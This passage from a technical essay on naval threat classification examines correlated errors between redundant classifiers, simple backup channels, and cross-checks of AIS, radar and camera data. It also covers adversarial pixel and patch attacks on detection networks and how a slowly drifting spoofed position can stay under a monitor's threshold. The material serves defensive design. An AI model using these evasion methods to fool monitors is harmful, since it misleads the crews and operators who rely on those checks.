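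The loss of accuracy can also be estimated. Suppose the conventional rules put 60 of the frigate's 1,000 daily air tracks on the operators' list because they come close enough, and both real threats are among them. A classifier that could remove tracks without endorsement would remove about 57 of the 58 harmless ones, leaving the operators three tracks to examine. It would also remove a real threat about once in 50 days. If a "harmless" label needs endorsement, and the check can confirm 50 of those 57 labels, the operators have ten tracks to examine each day, seven more than without the boundary.

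In exchange, a threat disappears from the list only if the classifier and the check are both wrong about it. If the check wrongly clears one threat in 100, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, that happens once in 5,000 days. If the check is wrong whenever the classifier is, it happens once in 50 days, the same as with no check.

The reply to the objection is also weaker for people outside the ship than for the ship itself. With 30 seconds left and no time for endorsement, ranking by motion alone keeps a real missile near the top of the list, but it also keeps a harmless aircraft on a similar course there, when an accurate label might have saved it. The officer can see the label, marked as unconfirmed, and must decide how much weight to give it.

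## Independence: when two sources of evidence fail together

The endorsing check on the frigate lets a threat drop off the list once in 5,000 days if its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, and once in 50 days if it is wrong whenever the classifier is. The actual rate depends on how often both are wrong about the same track, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), use the standard definition. Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Write P(A) for the chance that source A is wrong about a case, and P(B|A) for the chance that B is wrong when A is. Then

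P(both wrong) = P(A) × P(B|A)

The probability that two sources both err is always P(A) × P(B|A), where P(A) is the first source's error rate and P(B|A) is the second's error rate on the cases the first gets wrong. Engineers may replace P(B|A) with the second source's ordinary error rate only if the errors are independent. If two sources are each wrong in 1% of cases, multiplying their error rates gives 0.01%, but the true rate of joint error can be anywhere from zero, if they never err on the same case, to 1%, if they always do.

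### Copies, suppliers, designs and sensors

Each kind of difference between two sources removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others, yet people often infer independence from a visible difference.

A second copy of a classifier protects the ship against a broken processor, but it has the same design flaws as the first. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which six image-reading models each attempted the same path-following puzzles three times. When two runs of one model both failed a puzzle, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

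A second supplier may have bought the same data as the first or started from the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. On the questions that both got wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models.

Two sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, since rain that blinds a camera may leave a radar usable. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, caution that this difference protects against physical failures of the sensors, not design faults in the software that processes their readings. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, for example, attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near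 Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data, in software that had no backup of a different design.

### Why hard cases defeat multiplication

Suppose the frigate carries two classifiers, and each mislabels 1% of tracks. All the errors fall in the hardest 5% of tracks, perhaps distant contacts in heavy rain, where each classifier is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors within that group are independent, both are wrong on 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard tracks, which is 0.2% of all tracks. That is twenty times the 0.01% that multiplying the overall rates would give.

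The classifiers in this example share no code, data or wiring, so the excess comes entirely from differences in how hard the tracks are. If one classifier is wrong about a track, the track must be hard, so the chance that the other is also wrong rises from 1% to 20%.

If the second classifier served as the endorsing check, and threats were no harder to classify than other tracks, the frigate would lose a threat from the list once in 250 days instead of once in 5,000. If an opponent always attacked in heavy rain, the classifiers would both miss the same 4% of threats, or about one every twelve days at two threats a day. A joint failure rate measured on peacetime traffic is of little use for estimating how often this would happen.

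Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result at NASA. They considered all the programs that different teams might write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in service gives

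P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Multiplication gives only the term (E[θ])². Since a variance is never negative, multiplication never overstates the joint failure rate in this model, and it is correct only if every input is equally difficult. In the frigate example the average is 0.01, its square is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0019. They add up to 0.002, or 0.2%.

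Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented set of five inputs and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time, and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, the pair would fail together only 0.0034% of the time. Adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where teams may use deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

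P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. For example, one of a frigate's two classifiers might use radar echoes and struggle in rain, while the other uses intercepted radio signals and struggles with aircraft that transmit little. Suppose each is still wrong on 20% of its own hardest 5% of tracks, but only 1% of all tracks are hard for both. They are then wrong together on 0.04% of tracks, a fifth of the earlier figure, and would never be wrong together if no tracks were hard for both.

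Such luck is hard to establish in advance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and the one experimental case they cite used deliberately planted errors. Making the second classifier more different can also make it too inaccurate. A classifier that mislabelled 30% of tracks at random would be fully independent of the first, but both would be wrong together on 0.3% of tracks. Two similar classifiers with 1% error rates were wrong together on only 0.2%.

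Both formulas describe averages over programs that developers might have written. Measuring θ(x) for a real contact would require commissioning many classifiers, so a navy has to count the joint failures of the pair it owns. To show with 95% confidence that the pair misses fewer than 0.01% of threats, the frigate would need to face about 30,000 threats without a joint miss, which would take 41 years at two a day. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the failure rates life-critical software needs.

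### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes the majority answer. Early analyses assumed that the teams' errors would be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption on a problem close to the frigate's, in which the program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

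Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers.

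The result angered supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed a casual programming process, classroom programmers and inadequate testing. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

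Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Two unrelated faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification settled so much of the design that the teams had little room to differ. According to their reply, a NASA-led group then used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also found dependent failures. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that group, which published its work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence.

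Redundancy still helped on average in their experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, while the average majority vote of three failed on about 0.004%. Some trios did worse than some single programs, however, so the average does not reliably predict how the particular set a navy has bought will perform. The programs were also small, none much longer than 1,000 lines. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between engineers that catches mistakes in the requirements.

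Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. If one model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Errors that learned models share

Nearly all the measurements on learned models come from outside navies. The closest to a ship's sensors is *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), in which ten types of classifier labelled the pixels of remote-sensing images. Overall accuracy depended heavily on the architecture, but of the pixels that at least one classifier got wrong, 30% were mislabelled by seven or more. In one run, all ten mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of those errors confused the same two classes in the same direction.

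Classifiers sometimes fail together because their shared input lacks the information they need. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model misclassified, where chance would have produced about three at most. The study points to ambiguity in the images, though it also lists shared training data as a possible cause. A second classifier cannot recover information that an image does not contain, but a different sensor might provide it.

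Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 language models that judged whether statements were true. They relate joint errors to the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and to the correlation ρ between the errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Simple classifiers, called probes, inferred each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the joint errors. Both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements in these mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With a second kind of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual errors were so common in this test that about half of the overlap would have occurred by chance.

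Correlation multiplies joint errors by a larger factor when errors are rare. At the frigate's 1% error rates, two independent classifiers would both be wrong on 0.01% of tracks. If the same correlations applied, both would be wrong on 0.37% of tracks at a correlation of 0.36, and on 0.27% at 0.26. Using a different model family would therefore remove about a quarter of the joint errors, but still leave 27 times as many as with independent classifiers.

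Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures separately how often two models are both wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The distinction matters for a monitor, the part of the system that compares sources while it runs. If the contact is a missile and one classifier reports "airliner" while the other reports "drone", the monitor can at least flag the disagreement, but if both report "airliner", the error goes undetected.

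With three or more sources, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine how often they all fail together. Three sources that are each wrong half the time can be independent in every pair, yet all three may be wrong together in a quarter of cases or in none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed together on 5.2% of questions in a mathematics benchmark, about 2.5 times the estimate from a statistical model fitted to the correlations. But on a science benchmark, there was no question among the 130 that all 52 models got wrong.

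People make more distinctive mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the errors of humans and vision models on an image test. The overlap ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. An operator who looks at the camera picture is therefore a useful second source, but probably less independent after seeing the classifier's label.

All these figures concern ordinary errors. Crafted inputs are more dangerous because an attacker can search for one that fools several models. Experiments on photographs have shown for more than a decade that an image altered to fool one network often fools another trained separately. Networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features, so the same small changes can mislead both. The rate varies widely with the models and the attack, and results on photographs do not establish a rate for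 radar or sonar. A navy should not treat a low correlation between errors on ordinary tracks as evidence of resistance to deception.

### One complex channel and one simple one

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, object to having one language model review another because the two often share training lineage and blind spots. Their engineering system leaves the final decision to fixed rules and validated physics. Littlewood and Rushby argue mathematically for pairing a complex system with a simpler one in this way. They developed the argument from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which has a primary channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired secondary channel. Either channel can shut the reactor down.

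Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel A fails on a given occasion with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the dangerous way, whatever happens. Let p_B be the probability that it is not perfect. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. Then

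P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B has a flaw. A failure by A suggests that the case is hard, which would make another complex channel more likely to fail too. It does not make a flaw in B more likely, because whether B has one was settled before the case arose.

On the frigate, channel B could be a rule that does not confirm "harmless" for any track able to reach the ship within two minutes. If the classifier misses 1% of threats and there is a 1% chance that the rule has a flaw, the bound is 0.01%, or one lost threat in 5,000 days. The rule would still apply if an opponent found a way to fool the classifier every time. However, it causes false alarms because it also keeps harmless aircraft on the list when they come close.

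The argument rests on strong assumptions. Perfection means freedom from the dangerous failure, so a proof that the code matches its specification is not enough if the specification is wrong. A single dangerous failure in final testing invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. The 1% for the rule is the judged probability that it has a flaw, not its failure rate. If the rule is flawed, every ship using it has the same flaw, and in the worst case each loses a threat every 50 days. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

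Finally, a single cause may defeat both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes, which makes the bound approximately C + p_A × p_B. Their illustrative values are 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for p_A and 0.01 for p_B, so common causes account for half of the total. If C were 0.1% on the frigate, the bound would rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, or one lost threat in about 450 days. Further improvements to the classifier or the rule would then barely lower the bound.

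### Common causes aboard a ship

A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005, which Littlewood and Rushby describe, shows how hard common causes are to spot. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both computers that controlled the pumps had known faults, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels independently, but its low-fuel alarm still depended on the control computers to reach the crew, because the warning system blocked it unless both of them had failed.

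On a warship, many apparently separate measurements depend on the ship's heading. Radar and cameras measure a contact's direction from the bow, and software adds the heading to get a compass bearing. If the heading is wrong by two degrees, both sensors place a contact 30 km away about one kilometre to the side of its true position, but still agree with each other. A report from another ship would expose the error because it does not depend on this ship's heading.

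GNSS errors can similarly make two sources fail together. The command system needs the ship's own position to turn a range and bearing into a place on the chart. If someone spoofs the receiver, as probably happened to the ships in the Black Sea in 2017, every converted track shifts by the same amount. Radar and camera may then agree that an aircraft is inside a civil air route when it is outside. GNSS also sets clocks, so two sensors that take their time from one receiver share any error in it. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, each second of clock error produces a position error of 250 metres.

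A shared track database can make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose the odds start even and the classifier's evidence favours "airliner" by ten to one, a probability of 91%. The frigate sends the label to another ship, which adds it to its own picture and sends it back. If the fusion software treats the returning label as new evidence, the odds rise to a hundred to one and the probability to 99%, although nobody has observed the aircraft again. Each label therefore needs a record of the measurements behind it. Two components that read the same track also share any tracking error in it.

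Two classifiers that never exchange a message can still make the same errors because of their training data. Their suppliers may have used the same navy recordings, labelled by the same analysts. If an analyst has labelled a decoy as a fishing boat, both classifiers can learn the mistake, and their wrong answers will count as correct on a test set from the same collection. Both will also have been trained on few examples of real attacks.

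Processors often share electrical power or chilled water. If each of two processors is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down together 0.01% of the time. A cooling fault that stops both for a further 0.1% of the time makes their joint downtime about eleven times as long. The crew will usually notice a complete stoppage, but a processor that slows down as it overheats may keep sending out-of-date labels. One faulty software update can also disable both machines, even if their power and cooling are separate.

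### Questions for judging a claim of independence

- Which error does the claim cover? Two sources may be independent in how often they stop working but not in how often they call a missile an airliner.
- Where do their inputs meet? Engineers should trace each source back to a physical measurement and mark every shared clock, heading, position, database and processing step.
- Who collected and labelled the training data, and did both models start from the same base model?
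- How many joint errors occurred in testing, and how does that number compare with the product of the two error rates?
- Do the joint errors cluster in particular weather, places or types of contact, and could an opponent choose those conditions?
- Has anyone tried to fool both sources with the same crafted input?
- Does either source, including a human operator, see the other's answer before giving its own?
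- Which single loss of power, cooling, network or compartment would silence both, and which single update reaches both?
- If the claim depends on one channel being simple enough to be perfect, what evidence supports that, and what happens when somebody finds a flaw?
- If the second source raises an alarm, can the first source or any shared software suppress it?

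## Cross-checking a learned output against other sensors

A label such as "airliner" implies a speed, an altitude and a transponder reply that other equipment on the frigate can check. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres per second and around ten kilometres up, and their transponders reply to radio challenges. A contact that approaches at 300 metres per second, five metres above the sea, cannot be an airliner, whatever score the classifier gave it. The monitor, which runs the cross-checks, can reject the label using a few fixed rules.

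A cross-check can confirm an output, contradict it, or leave it unconfirmed because no other sensor could observe the contact. Real contacts are often unconfirmed, so a monitor that treats "unconfirmed" as "contradicted" will cast doubt on real threats. Even an apparent contradiction may have an innocent explanation.

| Check | Apparent contradiction | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
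| Same position | AIS places a ship where the radar finds open water | The AIS report is several minutes old |
| Plausible motion | A ship jumps 40 km in one minute | Two ships use the same identity number |
| Matching size or type | A "250-metre tanker" returns the echo of a buoy | The crew entered the wrong length |
| Matching emissions | A "fishing boat" transmits with a military radar | The signal came from another ship on the same bearing |

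### The position test

Two sensors never place a contact at exactly the same point, so the monitor needs a rule for how large a gap is too large. Suppose the frigate's radar has a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 m along each of two axes, east and north, and AIS has one of 20 m. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference along each axis is 100² + 20² = 10,400 square metres. For a gap of Δx metres east and Δy metres north, the test score is

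d² = (Δx² + Δy²) / 10,400

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which allows for unequal and correlated errors, and uses it to reject outliers and detect faults. If neither sensor is faulty or compromised and the stated errors are right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. In two dimensions, the chance that d² exceeds a value t is e^(−t/2), which is 1% at t = 9.21. A monitor that uses this limit will therefore wrongly fail one in 100 comparisons under these conditions.

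The limit corresponds to a gap of about 310 m. A measured gap of 300 m scores 90,000 / 10,400 = 8.7 and passes. A gap of 500 m scores 24 and fails. Sensors working correctly would produce a gap that large only about once in 166,000 comparisons.

A false-alarm rate of one in 100 comparisons is too high if the monitor acts on every failed comparison. With 40 ships in view and one comparison a minute for each, it would raise 24 false alarms an hour. Designers can widen the limit to reduce false alarms, but this also lets a deceiver create a larger gap without detection. If designers assumed a radar error of 200 m when the true figure was 100 m, a gap of 600 m would pass the check.

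A single error figure is also wrong at most ranges. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that combines radar, AIS and camera data, and notes that radar position error grows with distance while AIS error stays fairly stable. A bearing error of half a degree displaces a contact by 44 m at a range of 5 km and 262 m at 30 km. The system compares speed and course as well as position, scales each difference by its expected error, and discards pairs that are too far apart. It then chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance, so two AIS reports cannot be matched to the same radar contact.

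The monitor must also adjust both measurements to the same time, because a ship moving at 10 metres per second travels 100 metres in the ten seconds between two reports. The test assumes that the measurements have independent errors, so a pass is weak evidence that the positions are correct if one false GNSS signal has shifted both.

### A false position that moves slowly

The test immediately detects a false position that jumps by several kilometres. It takes longer to detect an attacker who starts from the true position and moves the false position away at a metre per second. The false position then shifts by only 10 m between reports, so no single step looks unusual, and the error takes about five minutes to reach the limit.

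The attacker could also stop at 250 m, where the average gap passes. Because the radar's error varies, about one comparison in three would still fail, compared with one in 100 for an honest ship. A monitor can exploit this by keeping a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + d² − 4)

When the sensors are accurate, d² averages 2, so the total tends to fall back to zero. With a steady false offset of 250 m, d² averages 8, so the total rises by about 4 with each comparison and passes an alarm level of 40 after roughly ten. An offset below about 140 m would not make the total rise steadily. An offset that small cannot hide a ship on the open sea, but it matters in a narrow channel. It could also let a false identity pass from one vessel to another nearby.

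A monitor that checks AIS against radar must use a track built from radar alone. Fusion software gives more weight to the more precise source. If the radar error is 100 m and the AIS error is 20 m, AIS receives about 96% of the weight, so a false AIS position that has drifted 1,000 m from the true position shifts the fused position by about 960 m. A monitor that compared AIS with the fused position would find a gap of only about 40 m.

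Filters that learn a sensor's bias have a similar weakness. Gammelli and colleagues recommend estimating the bias along with the other quantities, so that the filter does not treat a steady calibration error as movement. But if an attacker introduces a false reading and increases it slowly, the filter may treat that as calibration error too. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the estimated bias is larger than the instrument could plausibly have.

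### Motion, size and emissions

Motion checks need only one source, so they are easy to apply at scale. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels for movements that no ship could make, and grouped them into persistent hotspots of GPS spoofing.

Impossible movements can also come from faults in how AIS messages are sent and received. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) tries to filter out such faults and checks whether several vessels show the same disturbance. Rowe, Lipow and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School found in *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (2024) that about one record in 1,200 from a week of US coastal AIS data implied a speed above 100 knots. They deleted those records as errors, which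 is sensible when training a classifier. A monitor should at least count such records before discarding them, because a sudden cluster in one area may be the first sign of interference.

Checks on a ship's size and type can only make distinctions that the evidence supports. When Rowe and colleagues predicted a ship's type from its dimensions and movements, combining cargo ships and tankers into one class raised accuracy from 83.1% to 93.9%. The two types have similar sizes and move in similar ways, so a track that looks like a cargo ship's is only weak evidence against a classifier's report of "tanker". A length of 12 m would be much stronger evidence against it.

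Emissions give a different kind of evidence, because a ship's radars and radios have features that its crew may find hard to change. Analysts can pair an AIS report with radio signals detected by a separate receiver. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) treats this problem statistically. They can also examine the AIS signal itself for a "fingerprint" left by small differences between transmitters. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tested fingerprinting at the Istanbul Strait with one receiver and three recording sessions over 13 days. Its detector adds up evidence from successive transmissions, like the running total in the position test, to check for unknown transmitters and for known vessels that use another's identity.

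As with the frigate's threat labels, false alarms can outnumber true ones where impostors are rare. If one vessel in 1,000 were an impostor, a detector that caught every impostor but also flagged 5% of genuine vessels would raise about 50 false alarms for each true one. The signals at Istanbul also changed between sessions, so a threshold set on the first day produced too many alarms later. A matching fingerprint shows only that the usual transmitter sent the message, so the position in it may still be false.

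### False tracks of warships, 2020–2021

On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS tracking sites showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts then found a pattern in the finer details of the messages and searched a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American or European, had track segments with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

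The analysts compared tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same time. None of the images showed a ship at the suspect position. As a control, they repeated the comparison for periods when the same vessels' AIS messages looked normal, and found a ship in the right place every time. One false track placed the 100-metre survey ship USNS *Bruce C. Heezen* in the North Sea, where a satellite radar image showed two fishing vessels of 35 m and 27 m but no larger ship. Because the radar had detected the smaller vessels, the absence of a larger one contradicted the AIS report.

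The track of the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* ran four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad and had the suspicious message pattern. Global Fishing Watch considered the voyage unlikely because it would probably have provoked a reaction and news coverage. No sensor had covered the area at the right time, so there was no image to compare with the track, and the position remained suspect but neither confirmed nor contradicted.

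How strongly a missing detection counts against a report depends on how likely the sensor was to detect a real object. If that probability is p, and the sensor would almost never report a contact in empty water, then

odds that the object is there = earlier odds × (1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a reported vessel is there. If it is a large ship, and the radar detects 95% of large ships at a given range but finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5%. If it is a small drone that the radar detects only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. A monitor that records both cases as "no radar match" discards this difference in the strength of the evidence.

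The false tracks were also politically dangerous. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but a live webcam and witnesses placed both ships at the dock in Odessa. Four days later, *Defender* did pass through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. The ship was broadcasting AIS during the passage, so there was a public record of its course.

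Global Fishing Watch suspects that somebody simulated these tracks and added them to the data from shore stations, so they probably never went out over the radio as ordinary AIS messages. One receiver in Poland supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. In a Euronews report (2021), Bjorn Bergman, who did the analysis, distinguished such simulated tracks from faulty transmitters that reverse their coordinates and from ships that receive manipulated GPS signals. If the tracks were simulated, a frigate's own AIS receiver would not have shown them, but a headquarters using an internet feed might have been misled. A crew therefore needs to know whether an AIS report came from its own antenna or from elsewhere.

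A missing AIS signal is much weaker evidence than a false one. Warships are not required to broadcast, and *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023) notes that gaps in other ships' tracks may result from technical problems, interference or weak signals as well as from deliberately switching AIS off. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar*, ships with something to hide have gradually been moving from not broadcasting to broadcasting false data, because gaps are easy to spot on tracking services. If so, a monitor that looks only for missing AIS signals will catch fewer of these ships.

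### The University of Plymouth experiments

The University of Plymouth has tested a combination of these checks on learned components, using an uncrewed research vessel, the *Bauza*. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) uses radar, AIS and camera data collected with the vessel off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Software placed all three inputs in a single image. Three small image-recognition networks, all YOLOv8 nano, then searched the image, one for each kind of input, and gave every contact a confidence score from 0 to 1.

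Each contact then went through three validation steps:

- **Multisensor validation** looks for the same contact in the other inputs. A ship that AIS reports within radar range should also have a radar echo.
- **Position validation** tests whether the matching contacts are in the same place. A 3 × 3 matrix converts a position on the radar display into a position in the camera image, and a probability distribution around that point allows for error.
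- **Metadata validation** compares the size in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A simple learned classifier, a support vector machine, labels the pair plausible or anomalous.

Each step raises the score by a fixed amount if the contact passes, and lowers it by the same amount if the contact fails:

new score = old score + δ × s

Here δ is the size of the adjustment, and s is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1 and shows it to a remote operator, but doesn't remove the contact.

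In the four experiments, the main measure of error was the average squared difference between the score and the true value (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one). The table gives the results with and without the validation steps, and for the other defences that Walter and colleagues tested.

| Experiment | Without validation | With validation | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | None tested |
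| 2. Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression 0.195; added noise 0.499 |
| 3. Deceptive patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | Training on such patches 0.199 |
| 4. One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | None tested |
| 4. Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | None tested |
| 4. Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | None tested |

The first experiment used 300 scenes in which all the contacts were real. Validation cut the error by 29%, partly because a rule that raises the scores of matching contacts is bound to help when no contacts are false. The results also became less consistent, with the standard deviation of the errors rising from 0.169 to 0.242. Average processing time rose from 0.098 to 0.278 seconds. The code was not optimised, and the extra 0.18 seconds is short compared with a four-second radar sweep, but it could matter on a small onboard computer.

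In the second experiment, a search algorithm altered the pixels of 100 scenes so that the networks would detect AIS and radar contacts that did not exist. Validation reduced the error by 35%, but JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from an image, reduced it by 61%. Walter and colleagues object that compression gave more variable results, can erase small distant vessels, and does nothing against false AIS messages. These are good reasons not to rely on compression alone, but a ship could use both validation and compression, as Walter and colleagues also suggest.

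The patch attack in the third experiment targeted only the camera network, to which the attacker had full access. Retraining that network with 197 example patches helped a little. Validation reduced the score of every false object to zero, most likely because none had a matching AIS or radar contact. But validation could do the same to a real kayak that appeared only on camera.

The fourth experiment is the most important for a warship. With one false contact, validation eliminated the error, which is the source of the study's headline figure of "up to 100%". With three, it reduced the error by only 20%, and the average score of a false contact was still 0.69. With five, the figures were 29% and 0.64. The defence improved only between three and five false contacts, although the study describes it as improving as their number grows. A likely reason for the sharp drop between one and three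 is that a false AIS contact can match a false radar contact, so each appears to confirm the other.

### Limits of the Plymouth design

The three inputs are not fully independent. AIS messages arrive as numbers, but the system draws them on a display and uses a neural network to read them back. This gives an attacker an image to manipulate. In the second experiment, one set of altered pixels could affect both the AIS and the radar readings. A fault in the software that assembles the image could affect all three inputs. The networks also belong to the same family. On a warship, the monitor could compare the original AIS and radar data directly and use a learned network only for the camera.

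Walter and colleagues intend the multisensor check only for contacts that ought to appear in several inputs, but the scoring formula allows only +1 or −1. Adding a neutral score, s = 0, for contacts that no other sensor could have detected would distinguish unconfirmed contacts from contradicted ones.

Developers choose the adjustments, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the contact is real. The study gives an increase of 0.3 as an example. If δ is 0.3 at every step, one pass cancels one failure, even when the failure is a physical impossibility and the pass is only a rough match of position.

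The study also states the rule in two ways that can give different scores. Its algorithm limits the score to between 0 and 1 after each check, while its final formula adds all the adjustments and limits the total once. Suppose a contact starts at 0.9, passes the first check and fails the other two, with δ = 0.3. Under the step-by-step rule, the score goes to 1.0 (cut from 1.2), then 0.7, then 0.4. Under the final formula, it is 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. If an operator ignored contacts below 0.5, this one would be ignored only under the step-by-step rule. The step-by-step score also depends on the order of the checks, since two failures followed by a pass would give 0.6.

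Average errors do not show how many real contacts an operator would dismiss at a given threshold, or how many false ones they would accept. The data came from one vessel in one coastal area, with no military targets. The study shows that cross-checks can defeat an attack on a single input, but it gives much less support for relying on them against several false contacts at once.

### Several models on the same data

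A cross-check that needs no additional sensors runs several models on the same data and treats disagreement as a sign of manipulation. Rowe (2023) argues in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of research for the US Navy, that an attacker will find it very difficult to fool more than one model. Altered images that fool one neural network often fool others, which is evidence against this claim, but Rowe proposes using very different methods, such as decision trees and Bayesian models alongside a neural network.

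Rowe and colleagues tested the models on a week of AIS data, which they condensed into 15,590 ship tracks. They altered features such as length, speed and distance from port by increasing amounts, and measured how well nine simple classifiers still identified the type of ship. The classifiers had very different weaknesses. One Bayesian model did about 70% worse when the largest change went in one direction than when it went in the other. Accuracy occasionally rose as the changes grew. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a majority vote of many decision trees, fell only from 100% to 99.7%.

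The random forest's measured accuracy is probably inflated, because the test data were altered versions of the training data and a random forest can come close to memorising the examples it has seen. The experiment measured only each model's accuracy, not how often disagreement between models would have revealed the manipulation. The data included few military ships, which Rowe lists among the hardest types to classify.

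The main limitation is that all the models use the same AIS messages. If a vessel consistently broadcasts a false length, several models may give the same wrong vessel type. Comparing models can reveal that one is unusually sensitive to a small change in the data, but only another source, such as a camera or radar, can show that the length is false.

### Compass, depth gauge and window

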